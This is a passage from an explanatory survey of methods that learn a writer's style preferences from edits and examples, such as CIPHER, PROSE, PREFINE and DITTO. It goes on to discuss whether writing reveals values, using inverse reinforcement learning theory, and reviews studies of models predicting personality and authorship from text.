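*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents CIPHER, which infers a profile from the changes a user makes to a model's drafts. CIPHER doesn't change the model's weights, which saves the cost of fine-tuning for each user and avoids invalidating the safety testing done before release.

For each new task, CIPHER finds the one or five most similar earlier tasks. It uses a small neural network to turn each task's text into a vector, then compares the vectors by cosine similarity. Each earlier task is stored with a short description of the user's preferences. GPT-4 merges these descriptions if there are several, then writes a draft based on the result. If the user changes the draft a lot, GPT-4 compares the two versions and writes a new description that would explain the edits. If the user changes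 little or nothing, CIPHER stores the description it just used, because GPT-4 would wrongly infer from the lack of edits that the user has no preferences.

The researchers tested CIPHER on PRELUDE, where the simulated user's hidden preferences depend on the type of document. For example, the user wants bullet points in summaries of encyclopedia articles and emojis in summaries of research papers. The assistant never learns which type of document it has received. Over 200 tasks, CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. An assistant that knew the true preferences reduced it by 86 and 94 per cent.

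Keeping separate descriptions for different tasks seems essential. When Gao and colleagues built one profile for all types of document, the user had to edit summaries 20 to 35 per cent more than with no profile. A profile pushes the model away from its usual style, which makes the output worse if the profile belongs to a different kind of text. PRELUDE exaggerates this problem because its preferences differ so much between types of document, but someone who writes jokes to friends and formal requests to faculty could run into it too.

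Seven people also compared 15 pairs of summaries after being told which style to imagine they preferred. In 11 of the pairs, the majority chose CIPHER's summary over one by a model with past edits in its prompt. Against a model that knew the true preferences, CIPHER's reported win rate is 23.7 per cent. No whole number of wins out of 15 gives that percentage, but CIPHER lost most of these comparisons.

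Some of the profiles were too generic to be very useful. After 12 tasks, the one for film reviews listed a "straightforward, clear, and concise writing style", which is how most models already write. The user actually wanted questions and answers, which CIPHER's profile included by the 123rd task. An early profile for encyclopedia articles correctly included bullet points but also a question-and-answer style, probably because CIPHER had retrieved a film review by mistake. The researchers reviewed the failures by hand and most often traced them to the step that explains the edits. For example, GPT-4 often missed that the user wanted a brief text or short sentences.

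### How PROSE revises a profile

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues designed PROSE to produce more specific profiles. It learns from texts that the user wrote without starting from a draft, and it lets the model try several times to describe each one.

When the user supplies a new text, PROSE retrieves up to three earlier texts for similar tasks, along with the profile lines it stored with them. The model merges these lines into a first description. It then does the user's task from the description alone, compares the result with what the user wrote, and revises the description to reduce the difference. Its instructions are to write short commands, make as few changes as possible and avoid softening existing lines. The model writes again from the revised description and repeats the comparison, up to five times in total. It stops early if its text matches the user's exactly or the description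 no longer changes.

PROSE then checks for consistency. The model splits every version of the description into single components and rates each component against each retrieved text, from −2 (strongly contradicted) to +2 (strongly confirmed). PROSE averages each component's ratings and drops any component whose average is below a threshold (0.5 for GPT-4o). It stores the remaining components with the new text.

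### An invented example

The user, emails and ratings in this example are invented. The user has supplied two emails. One reads "Can't make Tuesday, sorry. Is Thursday any good?" The other reads "Thanks for feeding the cat. He's fatter, which I blame on you. Anything I can do in return?" PROSE has stored two lines based on these emails, "be friendly" and "be brief". The user now adds an email to a climbing club: "Saturday's off, sorry all. The forecast is biblical. I can drive three people to the indoor wall instead. Any takers?"

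From the two stored lines, the model writes "Hi everyone! I hope you're all well. Unfortunately, we need to cancel Saturday's trip because of the weather." It compares this with the user's email and adds four lines to the description: put the main point first, leave out greetings, exaggerate about the weather, and end with a question. Its second attempt begins "Saturday is cancelled. The forecast is apocalyptic, catastrophic and frankly rude." The exaggeration is overdone, so the model replaces the instruction to exaggerate with "make one dry joke". It also adds "apologise early" and "offer people a lift". It makes no further changes after the third attempt.

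The model now checks every component against the two earlier emails:

| Component | Meeting email | Cat email | Mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be friendly | 0 | 2 | 1 | Keep |
| Be brief | 2 | 2 | 2 | Keep |
| Put the main point first | 2 | 2 | 2 | Keep |
| Leave out greetings | 2 | 2 | 2 | Keep |
| End with a question | 2 | 2 | 2 | Keep |
| Make one dry joke | 0 | 2 | 1 | Keep |
| Apologise early | 2 | 0 | 1 | Keep |
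| Exaggerate about the weather | 0 | 0 | 0 | Drop |
| Offer people a lift | 0 | 0 | 0 | Drop |

The check removes the two lines that fit only the climbing email. It keeps "apologise early" because the meeting email supports it and the cat email doesn't contradict it. This user may want to stop apologising, but PROSE can't detect that because it checks only whether a trait recurs. The user can see the line and delete it, though.

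### Profiles against raw examples

The researchers tested PROSE on PLUME, whose simulated users each supplied five texts. The table gives mean per-component scores over four models: two sizes of Qwen2.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. PLUME's scale runs from −2 to +2. The last column rescales each method's score so that using no profile is 0 and using the true preferences is 100.

| What the model had in its prompt | Mean score | Share of the possible gain |
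|---|---|---|
| No profile | −1.00 | 0 |
| CIPHER's profile | 0.14 | 40 |
| PROSE's profile | 1.07 | 73 |
| Raw examples | 1.37 | 84 |
| PROSE's profile and raw examples | 1.49 | 88 |
| True preferences | 1.83 | 100 |

PROSE leads CIPHER by 33 points in the last column, but most of that lead came from better prompts. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also ran a version that infers a profile in one step, as CIPHER does, but uses PROSE's prompt wording. It scored 0.74, so the wording accounts for roughly 0.60 of the 0.93 gap between the two methods' mean scores.

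The repeated revisions account for much of the remaining improvement. A profile inferred from the user's text alone scored 0.65. Letting the model compare that text with one draft of its own raised the score to 0.76, and allowing several revisions raised it to 0.98. Writing a new draft after each revision raised it to 1.07. Without the consistency check, the full method scored 1.02. The standard errors are about 0.05, so the effects of the new drafts and the consistency check could be due to chance.

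Raw examples scored higher than the profile on average, but the gap depended heavily on the model. With the smaller Qwen model, PROSE scored 0.67 and the examples about 1.4. With GPT-4o, the strongest of the four, PROSE scored 1.35 and the examples 1.32, effectively a tie. If stronger models write better profiles, current models may do better than GPT-4o did.

GPT-4o's profiles were also much shorter than the examples, averaging about 490 characters compared with about 6,500. Building a profile took about six times as many tokens as the one-step version, but PROSE does this work only when the user supplies a new text, whereas examples lengthen the prompt with every request.

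Using both the profile and the examples gave the best average score, but the whole gain came from emails, where the score rose from 1.39 to 1.65. Adding the profile made no difference for summaries. In the evaluation with 16 people, participants preferred the texts from PROSE with examples to those from examples alone in 69.4 per cent of choices, and to CIPHER's in 91.8 per cent. This is good evidence for adding a profile to the examples, at least for the benchmark's users. It doesn't show that a profile can replace the examples, because participants never judged texts written from PROSE's profiles alone.

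### Tone and format

With GPT-4o, examples worked better than profiles when the user wanted a strong overall format, such as a forum post summarised as a tweet. Profiles worked better when tone mattered more, as with a user who wanted to be "sharply critical" in emails about paper reviews.

The models had trouble naming a format and tended to list its features instead. In one run, the true preferences included writing in the style of a tweet. After five revisions, the description listed capitals, ampersands, a few emojis and one or two hashtags, but never mentioned tweets. A text could have all of these features and still be three paragraphs long. An example tweet shows the length and layout directly.

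Tone is probably harder to pick up from examples because the model has to separate it from the many details about particular papers. A direct instruction may also override the model's habit of being polite more easily than a few harsh emails would. But this comparison covers only nine simulated users, each with a mix of tone and format preferences. A user who wants a fixed layout should probably keep an example of it in the prompt alongside the profile.

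### Where written profiles fail

PROSE's profiles were less accurate than its writing scores suggest. GPT-4o rated their similarity to the true preferences at 1.49 on a scale from 0 to 4, between "slightly" and "moderately" similar. CIPHER's profiles scored 1.44, although they led to much worse texts. Length may explain why the two scores were so close. With GPT-4o, PROSE's profiles were seven or eight times as long as CIPHER's, so they probably contained more correct details but also more irrelevant ones.

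Some irrelevant lines in a profile come from a single text. PROSE, for example, inferred instructions to mention geographical context early and to include metric prefixes. The consistency check is good at removing such lines, but they seldom do much harm because the model tends to ignore them when they don't apply. Lines that recur because the user's texts share a subject are harder to catch. PROSE inferred "highlight internal conflict" for a user who summarised forum posts, many of them about personal problems. The check can also remove a useful line because of one wrong word, as when it dropped "use rhetorical questions sparingly" for a user who asked them often.

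Profiles are also sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. When the researchers sorted the components by length before merging them, instead of keeping the model's order, performance fell by 11 per cent on average. Users who tidy their profiles could therefore make them less effective without changing their meaning.

With real writers, a vague style instruction can be worse than none. Cho and colleagues used OPRO to optimise instructions for a style-embedding score on the student texts in CMCC. With these instructions, GPT-4o won 3 per cent of comparisons with DITTO and Claude 3 Sonnet won 2 per cent. When the prompt contained only the task, GPT-4o won 9 per cent and Claude 3 Sonnet won 12 per cent. OPRO's instructions included using "rhetorical devices, simple sentence structures, and easy vocabulary", which would suit thousands of students. OPRO receives only a score for each instruction,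 while PROSE compares the model's text with the user's and describes the differences. The OPRO results are therefore evidence against generic instructions rather than against profiles in general.

Another test by Cho and colleagues casts more doubt on the value of profiles. Each model first analysed the style of an author's examples, then wrote using both the analysis and the examples. On the student texts, GPT-4o won 41.0 per cent of comparisons with DITTO this way, and Claude won 71.5 per cent. With the examples alone, they had done slightly better, at 42.5 and 74.0 per cent.

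PLUME's users write from a list of preferences, so a list can describe them completely. Real students don't write that way, which may be why adding a description to their examples didn't help. Another possible reason is that the models had only one attempt at the analysis and no draft of their own to compare with the student's text. Running PROSE on the student texts would show which explanation is right.

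### Using a profile to judge drafts

A model can also use a profile to criticise a draft, as *PREFINE* (Ueda and Takayanagi, 2025) does for stories. The system first infers a description of a reader's tastes from past choices or reviews. The model then plays that reader and writes three to five criteria for a good story. It scores a draft on each criterion, suggests changes and rewrites the story, up to seven times. The reader's history shows what they enjoyed reading rather than how they write, so the method aims to satisfy their tastes more than to match their style.

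One test of PREFINE used PerDOC, a dataset of readers' choices between story plots. An LLM judge preferred PREFINE's stories to those from a prompt containing the reader's history in 67 per cent of comparisons, and to those from Self-Refine, which revises every story by the same general criteria, in 83 per cent. The personal criteria mattered more than the description of the reader. PREFINE's win rate against the history prompt was still 66 per cent when the raw history replaced the description, but fell to 55 per cent when the criteria were removed and the description kept. However, the judge's choice changed in about half of all cases when the researchers swapped the order of the stories, and they discarded those cases.

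The gains were smaller on film synopses. GPT-4o gave PREFINE's synopses an average of 7.49 out of 10, compared with 7.34 for Self-Refine and 7.23 for the history prompt. PREFINE scored the same 7.49 without the personal criteria. Fourteen graduate students saw more of a difference when they ranked synopses written for their own tastes. PREFINE's average rank was 1.35, ahead of Self-Refine at 1.98 and the history prompt at 2.67. Self-Refine beat the history prompt without using any information about the reader, so some of PREFINE's lead over the history prompt probably comes from revision itself. Revision also takes a lot of compute. On PerDOC, each round adds about 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and every new story needs its own rounds.

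Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefReward*, use a profile made of numbers. They start with 41 style labels, such as "formal", "vivid" and "humor". As a model reads one of the user's old texts, PrefReward records after each token how probable the model considers each label as the next word, ignoring all other words. It averages these probabilities over the text and then over ten texts, which gives a distribution $\bar{p}_u$ for the user. The model writes ten answers to the new prompt, and PrefReward chooses the answer $y$ with the highest reward

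$$R(y) = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_y \,\|\, \bar{p}_u\big),$$

where $p_y$ is the same kind of distribution for that answer. It therefore picks the answer whose mix of labels is closest to the user's.

The improvement on product reviews was small. With Llama 2 7B, ROUGE-1 rose from 0.314 without personalisation to 0.316. With a version of Gemma 2B fine-tuned for the task, PrefReward scored 0.339, compared with 0.328 for the best prompt containing the user's old reviews. Shorter lists of 5 or 10 labels did worse than the full 41. Wu and colleagues had no human judges, and it isn't clear that the label probabilities measure style. A model might assign a high probability to "humor" because the product is a comedy, even if the review is serious. Users can read such a profile, but they can't use a list of style labels to request emails without greetings.

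### Correcting a profile and moving it to another model

A readable profile is most useful if people can spot its mistakes. Users weren't asked to correct one in the CIPHER and PROSE studies. The nearest evidence is from PREFINE, whose participants rated how well the criteria suited them. Those who rated the criteria higher also tended to prefer their stories more, which suggests that people can recognise a good profile. But as Ueda and Takayanagi acknowledge, some participants may have rated everything highly. Correcting a profile should at least be easier than writing a prompt from scratch.

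There is better evidence that a plain description can work on several models. In the PLUME tests, every model, from the smaller Qwen to GPT-4o, scored about 1.8 when given the true preferences. TICL's prompts, which contain one model's mistakes, worked badly on another. PROSE's profiles may transfer better than TICL's prompts but less well than plain descriptions, since they worked best with their components in the order the model had chosen. Each model in the PROSE tests used only profiles it had written, so a user who switches models should compare a few texts before relying on the old profile.

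A profile usually contains less private information than the emails it is based on, because a line such as "make one dry joke" includes no names or appointments. It can still include something the user never meant to disclose. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues warn that people may see inferring their preferences as an invasion of privacy, and recommend doing it only with their explicit consent.

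## The argument from writing style to deeper preferences

A profile line such as "be brief" describes how someone writes emails. It is tempting to read more into it, for example that the user respects other people's time, and to expect a model trained on those emails to respect it too. That expectation rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Writing is a series of choices.
2. A writer's choices reflect what the writer values.
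3. A model that reproduces the choices has therefore learned the values.
4. Such a model will choose as the writer would in new situations.

If the argument works, an assistant could learn from seven emails how the user writes, and might also learn which invitations to decline on the user's behalf.

### Writing as a series of choices

The best support for treating writing as evidence of values comes from research on robots. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) interprets many kinds of human behaviour as choices from a set of options, made roughly in line with a reward. The set is often implicit. For instance, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that the person preferred it to stop. People also reveal preferences without meaning to. Shoes lined up at the front door, for example, are evidence that somebody wanted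 them that way.

In the simplest version of the model, the probability that a person picks option $c$ from the set $C$ is

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\,b\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\,b\, r(\psi(c'))}}.$$

Here $\psi(c)$ is what the option leads to, such as the robot's path after an instruction, and $b$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and $b = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. By Bayes' rule, each choice is evidence about $r$. Under this model, every phrase in a piece of writing is informative, because the writer could have used another.

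But this depends on knowing the set of options. Jeon and colleagues warn that nobody observes an implicit set, and that getting it wrong can lead to inferring the wrong reward. Suppose a writer has only ever thought of one way to close an email. The set then has one member, the formula gives it a probability of 1 under every reward, and the closing line is no evidence of the writer's values. Much of style may be like this. A second-language writer who leaves out articles isn't choosing to omit them, and a news reporter puts the main fact first because the genre requires it.

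One reply, that people choose their genres and can live with the habits they keep, is partly right. But people usually follow a convention to avoid looking odd, which nearly everyone wants to do, and they can't have approved of a habit they have never noticed.

Habits can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. To combine several observations, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities, which assumes that the observations are independent once we know the reward. Suppose an apology is twice as likely from someone who values apologising as from someone who doesn't. If each apology was a separate decision, seven emails with apologies favour the explanation that the writer values apologising by 128 to one. If a single habit produced all seven, they favour it by only about two to one.

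### Choices, mistakes and second thoughts

The participants in DITTO's user study could have accepted GPT-4's drafts, but often changed nearly half the text, which suggests that they cared about getting it right. Their choices can be informative without being perfect. Jeon and colleagues derive their formula for someone who settles for an option that is, on average, close enough to the best, and $b$ is smaller for a less demanding person. If one phrase is better than another by one unit of reward, a careful writer with $b = 2$ picks the better one with odds of 7.4 to one, and a careless writer with $b = 0.2$ with odds of 1.2 to one. Random carelessness therefore weakens the evidence but doesn't reverse it, and more text can make up for the loss.

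Repeated mistakes are more of a problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that people make systematic errors, which mislead any method that treats errors as noise. Someone who apologises too much does so in email after email, so more text makes the model more confident of the wrong conclusion about what they want. Similarly, people who keep failing at something they could do don't necessarily want to fail.

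People may also reject a habit once they think about it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky on a puzzle about choosing between risky options. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. It isn't obvious whether their earlier or later judgements better reflect their values.

DITTO partly addresses this, because a demonstration can be a text that the user edited until satisfied. Editing lets the user remove an unwanted apology, but only if they notice it. They might also be satisfied with an email when they write it and dislike it a year later.

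### Many rewards for the same texts

DITTO's derivation supports the step from reproducing a user's choices to learning their values only if the user acts like a policy that maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a known reference model. Under that assumption, each policy corresponds to one reward, up to a constant for each prompt, so a model that matched the user's choices exactly would contain the user's reward. The ideal trained model satisfies the assumption, but there is no reason to think that a person writing an email does.

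Without that assumption, many rewards fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, made this a central issue for the field. For texts, the difficulty is easy to see. If the user's text $y_i$ is the best answer to prompt $x_i$, then

$$r(x_i, y_i) \ge r(x_i, y) \quad \text{for every other text } y.$$

A reward of zero for every text meets this condition, and so does a reward of 1 for each of the user's texts and zero for everything else. The condition also doesn't constrain the reward for prompts the user hasn't answered, unless we assume something that links one prompt to another. Ng and Russell suggest picking the reward that most clearly separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. This gives a definite answer, but it doesn't show that the person has that reward.

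Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant never changes what an optimal agent does. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states express the same preferences on different scales.

The ambiguity matters when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose the environments freely can remove this kind of ambiguity with a few experiments, if the agent acts optimally in each. For a writer, a new environment would be a new recipient or occasion, so seven emails to the same friend are more like one experiment repeated seven times.

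A model may not need to learn the user's values to write good emails. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents a method whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's, judged by the expert's own reward, even though the method may never recover that reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features such as length and warmth. A model whose emails match the user's on the average of every feature then earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. That is enough for someone who only wants more emails of the same kind, but it means that success on familiar emails isn't evidence that the model has learned the user's values.

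### Two terse writers

Two hypothetical users, Ruth and Sam, have sent identical emails in reply to the same messages. A typical one reads "Thursday at 3 works. I'll bring the figures." Ruth writes this way to save her readers time, and Sam does so because he is in a hurry.

Suppose each wants to minimise a cost

$$w \times \text{minutes spent writing} \;+\; v \times \text{minutes spent reading}.$$

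Ruth cares mostly about $v$, and Sam has $v = 0$. The short reply takes one minute to write and a tenth of a minute to read, while a longer, more polite reply would take four minutes to write and half a minute to read. The short reply takes less time both to write and to read, so it is the better choice for every combination of weights. The same is true of all the other emails they have sent.

Now a new colleague has to make a decision by noon, and the relevant facts are scattered through a thread of forty messages. Sam forwards the thread with "See below. Thoughts?", which takes him half a minute but leaves the colleague with twenty minutes of reading. Ruth writes a summary, which takes her ten minutes and the colleague two minutes to read. The summary takes less weighted time if $10w + 2v < 0.5w + 20v$, which holds when a minute of the reader's time ($v$) counts for more than about 0.53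 of a minute of the writer's ($w$).

No one could have predicted this difference from their earlier emails. Each text was equally likely under the two explanations, so by Bayes' rule the texts don't change the odds between the explanations. The same limit applies to DITTO, few-shot prompting and written profiles. A method given only these prompts and texts gets the same input for Ruth and Sam, so it produces the same model for both, apart from random variation. When that model answers the new colleague, it can't match what both of them would have written.

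Copying their style could also be wrong on routine emails. Sam is terse mostly because writing takes effort, so he may be happy to send longer emails once a model writes them. Ruth still wants short emails because her readers have to read them.

Emails written in haste often contain traces of it, such as typos and unanswered questions, and a model could learn to recognise them. But a fast, accurate typist leaves few, and four short emails may contain none. A typo is also ambiguous evidence of haste, since Ruth may care about her readers' time without caring about spelling.

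### When the writer's failings are unknown

The case is harder with a third user, Nina, who wants to write summaries but always runs out of time. Like Sam, she forwards the thread, and she would forward the next forty too. If an assistant wrote the summary, Nina would have what she always meant to send, but Sam would have to check a text he didn't want.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe such cases with a planner $p$, which includes all of a person's biases and failings and turns their reward $R$ into behaviour $\pi$, so that $p(R) = \pi$. Sam has an efficient planner and a reward that concerns his own time, while Nina has an unreliable planner and a reward that concerns other people's time. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. Even perfect knowledge of what someone does therefore doesn't narrow down what they want, unless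 we assume something about how they plan. Changing the environment, which distinguished Ruth from Sam, may not help.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and they show that several absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. In one, the person wants nothing and happens to write these emails. In another, the person's only wish is to do whatever they do at each moment. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart of similar length in which the person wants the opposite and is as bad as possible at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones because they have to specify a person's many biases.

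The theorem matters in practice because it covers pairs like Sam and Nina, where both explanations are believable, as well as cases like Ruth's, where nobody would seriously conclude that she hates her readers and keeps helping them by mistake. Yet people judge each other's motives every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions can't come from observing behaviour alone.

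A language model has probably absorbed many such assumptions from text in which people explain each other's behaviour, so it may guess motives better than the theorem suggests. But these assumptions vary between people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. If the user's texts leave the motive unclear, the model relies on what other people would typically think.

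### The mentorship email

The mentorship application email from DITTO's user study is a better test of the argument than the *Tenet* email, because the participant changed the request itself. GPT-4 had written a request for general advice on applying, which the participant replaced with a question about whether any of a few named faculty members were taking students that summer.

The new email barely does what the prompt asked, since it doesn't ask for advice on preparing an application. That makes the change more informative. The participant had the draft's request on screen and replaced it, so we know at least one option they rejected, and habit is an unlikely explanation. Jeon and colleagues add that the kind of feedback a person chooses is also evidence. For example, someone who switches a robot off has also decided not to correct its path. Similarly, a participant who replaced the draft's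 request when they could have just adjusted its wording probably thought the request was wrong.

Edits to content should usually be better evidence of what a user wants than edits to phrasing, because content has more effect on what happens next. If the email asks for names, the reply will probably contain names, but changing "Warm regards" to "Thank you!" is unlikely to affect the reply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person who wants advice would delete the request for it 2 per cent of the time, and a person who doesn't would delete it 60 per cent of the time. Deleting the request is then 30-to-one evidence that the person doesn't want advice. If people who value informality write "Thank you!" half the time and others write it 30 per cent of the time, the phrase is less than two-to-one evidence that the person values informality.

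There are exceptions. The participant who replaced *Inception* with *Tenet* may have written about the first film that came to mind. Small wording changes can also matter, as when a model dropped the "perhaps" from a student's essay.

Even in the mentorship email, the reason for the change isn't clear. The participant may like to ask busy people only questions they can answer in a line. The participant may also find general requests for advice insincere, already know how to write an application, or simply have needed those names that week. All of these reasons would produce the same email here, but different emails on other occasions.

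Shaikh and colleagues print what DITTO wrote for this participant on a new task, an email requesting mentorship opportunities for an undergraduate research position. The email includes questions about which programmes were "still accepting applications" and what their deadlines were. DITTO seems to have learned to write narrow, practical questions, but the new prompt is itself about finding opportunities, so another model might have produced the same ones, and the paper prints no other method's output for comparison. The email also mentions an interest in stipends, which doesn't appear in the printed demonstration. This single example is encouraging but consistent with several of the explanations above.

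Content edits have another drawback for a method like DITTO, which probably learns best from what recurs in a user's texts. The question about faculty applies to one programme in one summer, so DITTO may learn little from the edit that best shows what the participant wanted.

### Local and general preferences

If a model did learn a user's reward, we could reasonably expect it to handle new situations. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a reward is usually a shorter and more robust description of a task than a list of actions for each case, which is why researchers try to infer it when a system has to work in new environments. For example, Ruth writes one-line replies because she cares about her readers' time, and a model that had learned this could also have predicted her long summary.

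The demonstrations may show only preferences about one kind of text. Shaikh and colleagues say that preferences shown through demonstrations are often "local", because users provide them in a specific domain. They leave the question of how such demonstrations affect a model's general behaviour to future work. A joke about the heat in an invitation to lab mates shows what the writer likes to send to lab mates. It is weak evidence about emails to a landlord, and weaker still about how the writer would want an assistant to negotiate the rent.

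DITTO's user study couldn't reveal much about this because its tasks were similar by design. GPT-4 suggested tasks for one domain and one audience, such as emails to personal friends, and was told to choose tasks that would lead to writing with "the same style or values", for example all casual or all honest. The participant who trained a model on an email to a friend about a film therefore tested it on an email to a friend about a recipe. Participants could also propose their own tasks, but they never had to change the audience. DITTO's win shows that its models generalise to new subjects within a familiar setting.

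Inverse reinforcement learning had a similar gap. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) observes that earlier methods aimed to mimic good behaviour in the environments they were given rather than to generalise to new tasks. It uses several tasks to narrow down the reward. The equivalent for a writing assistant would be to train it on emails to friends, then ask the user to judge an email to a landlord.

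### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Varying the audience is the easiest improvement. A user who can supply only four demonstrations could write to a friend, a manager, a stranger and someone who has just had bad news. If all four emails are short, the user probably prefers brevity in general, but if only the email to the manager is short, the preference is limited to that audience. However, DITTO seems to do better when demonstrations resemble each other, so the set that reveals most about a person's values may be worse for learning their style.

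A situation in which two values conflict can distinguish between explanations that fit routine emails equally well. Suppose a user is equally likely to be like Ruth or like Sam, and each acts as expected on the forty-message thread 90 per cent of the time. One answer to that prompt moves the odds from even to nine to one, whereas a thousand more emails about Thursday at three would leave them even. Jeon and colleagues propose choosing the type of feedback in the same way, by asking for whichever type is expected to give the most information about the reward. In their experiments, demonstrations were most useful at first, and comparisons were most useful later, once the system had a rough estimate of what the person wanted. A writing assistant could likewise start with a few demonstrations, then show the user a bare forward and a summary and ask which one to send.

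The user's answer would also help with Nina, whose own emails would never have shown that she wanted a summary. She would probably choose the summary because she no longer has to write it. Sam might choose it too if checking it took no time, so the assistant would still have to ask the user why.

A stated reason can settle what the texts leave open. For example, "I cut this because she gets 200 emails a day" immediately distinguishes Ruth from Sam. The model still has to interpret the reason sensibly. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot told not to go into the water. Standing still would obey the instruction, but someone who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. Likewise, a user who asks for brevity in emails about meetings probably doesn't want a two-line letter of condolence.

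The reasons people give are not fully reliable either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions, and people can fail to notice their own biases. Sam might say, and believe, that he writes short emails out of consideration for his readers. If he then keeps forwarding forty-message threads, the assistant has grounds to doubt his explanation, though the same explanation could be true of Nina.

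## What models can predict about people from their writing

Ruth and Sam wrote identical emails, so no model could have told them apart. Most people's writing does differ, though, and a model trained on a lot of text may be able to predict age, temperament or political views from differences that tend to go with them. Researchers have most often tested predictions of personality. Tests of opinion predictions mostly use people's survey answers instead of their writing, and there is even less evidence on values.

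### Content and style

A model could infer that a writer is over sixty from a mention of grandchildren or from the writer's punctuation. The argument that a model can infer people's values from their style depends on clues like punctuation, because any model can repeat what a text states outright.

Arefin and Hammad checked 250 people's tweet histories for details that might identify them. They found personal details in 81.6 per cent of the histories and slang or other informal language in 98.8 per cent, but direct clues to age or other demographic traits in only 18.8 per cent. For most of these people, a model would have to infer such traits indirectly. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) notes, however, that classifiers for author traits generally overfit to one kind of text, so a system that can guess gender from tweets may fail on emails.

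Models can sometimes identify an author from content alone. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the titles and abstracts of 34 recent papers on language processing and asked who works on each topic. The model correctly named at least one author for 53 per cent of the papers, and for 12 per cent when given only five keywords. The full text gave better results than the abstract, but it also contains more content, so style may not explain the improvement.

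*A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) separated style from topic more cleanly by training models on the works of eight authors with only one kind of word left in the texts. With only content words, the models learned patterns specific to six of the authors. With only function words, such as "of" and "the", they did so for five. Function words carry little information about topic, so style does help identify people, but identifying someone by their style doesn't reveal their temperament. The test also separates style from topic imperfectly, because *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) cites work in which many features of style thought to be independent of topic varied with it.

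### Personality from essays and tweets

Most personality studies use the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and become upset). People rate themselves on a questionnaire, and a model estimates the same scores from their texts.

Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, used essays by 2,347 psychology students who had spent 20 minutes writing down whatever came to mind. GPT-4o's estimates of the students' traits correlated with their own ratings at between 0.24 and 0.28, depending on the trait. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.27 means the model would rank two random students correctly on a trait about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

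The model did worse with 294 Twitter users, most of whom supplied 100 tweets. The correlations averaged 0.13, and the one for openness was slightly negative. Yet the model's accuracy for openness was 76 per cent by another measure, which subtracts the typical error from 100 per cent. Most of these users rated themselves as fairly open, so a similar guess for everyone is usually close, even if it doesn't show who is more open. Despite the negative correlation, the model's stated confidence for openness averaged 0.79 out of 1, higher than for most other traits.

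Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, asked five models a yes-or-no question about each trait, using student essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. They found no consistently reliable combination of model and prompt. Adding descriptions of the traits to the prompt made the models more likely to answer yes. The simpler prompt told the model to evaluate "the content of the text, not the person", but the correct answers came from the person's questionnaire. That instruction may explain some of the poor results.

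In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models score personality from streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' scores agreed with people's self-ratings about as well as other people's ratings do, or better, and the average of the seven models' scores did best. Averaging cancels some of each model's errors, which may partly explain why these results were much more favourable than those from studies of single models.

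A model can match the judgement of someone who knows you without being very accurate. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* reports an average correlation of 0.42 between models' ratings and people's own reports of psychological problems. Ratings by friends, family and clinicians correlate with self-reports at 0.43 to 0.45. With a correlation of 0.42, a model's ratings would put two people in the same order as their own reports about 64 per cent of the time.

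### Training on other people's scores

A model can predict personality better if it is first trained on people whose scores are known. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 518 people, who spoke about 2,955 words each on average. Prompting GPT-5 mini gave weak and inconsistent results. After GPT-4.1 mini was fine-tuned on 80 per cent of the participants, its predictions for the rest correlated with their actual scores at up to 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness.

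These are the highest correlations in any of the personality studies here, but they may partly reflect what the interviews were about. The interviews came from five earlier projects, with firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, injured adults, first-year students and other adults, and each project used its own questions. A model can easily recognise a firefighter's interview. If differences between the groups' averages accounted for a quarter of the variance in conscientiousness, a model that only recognised the group and predicted its average would reach a correlation of 0.5.

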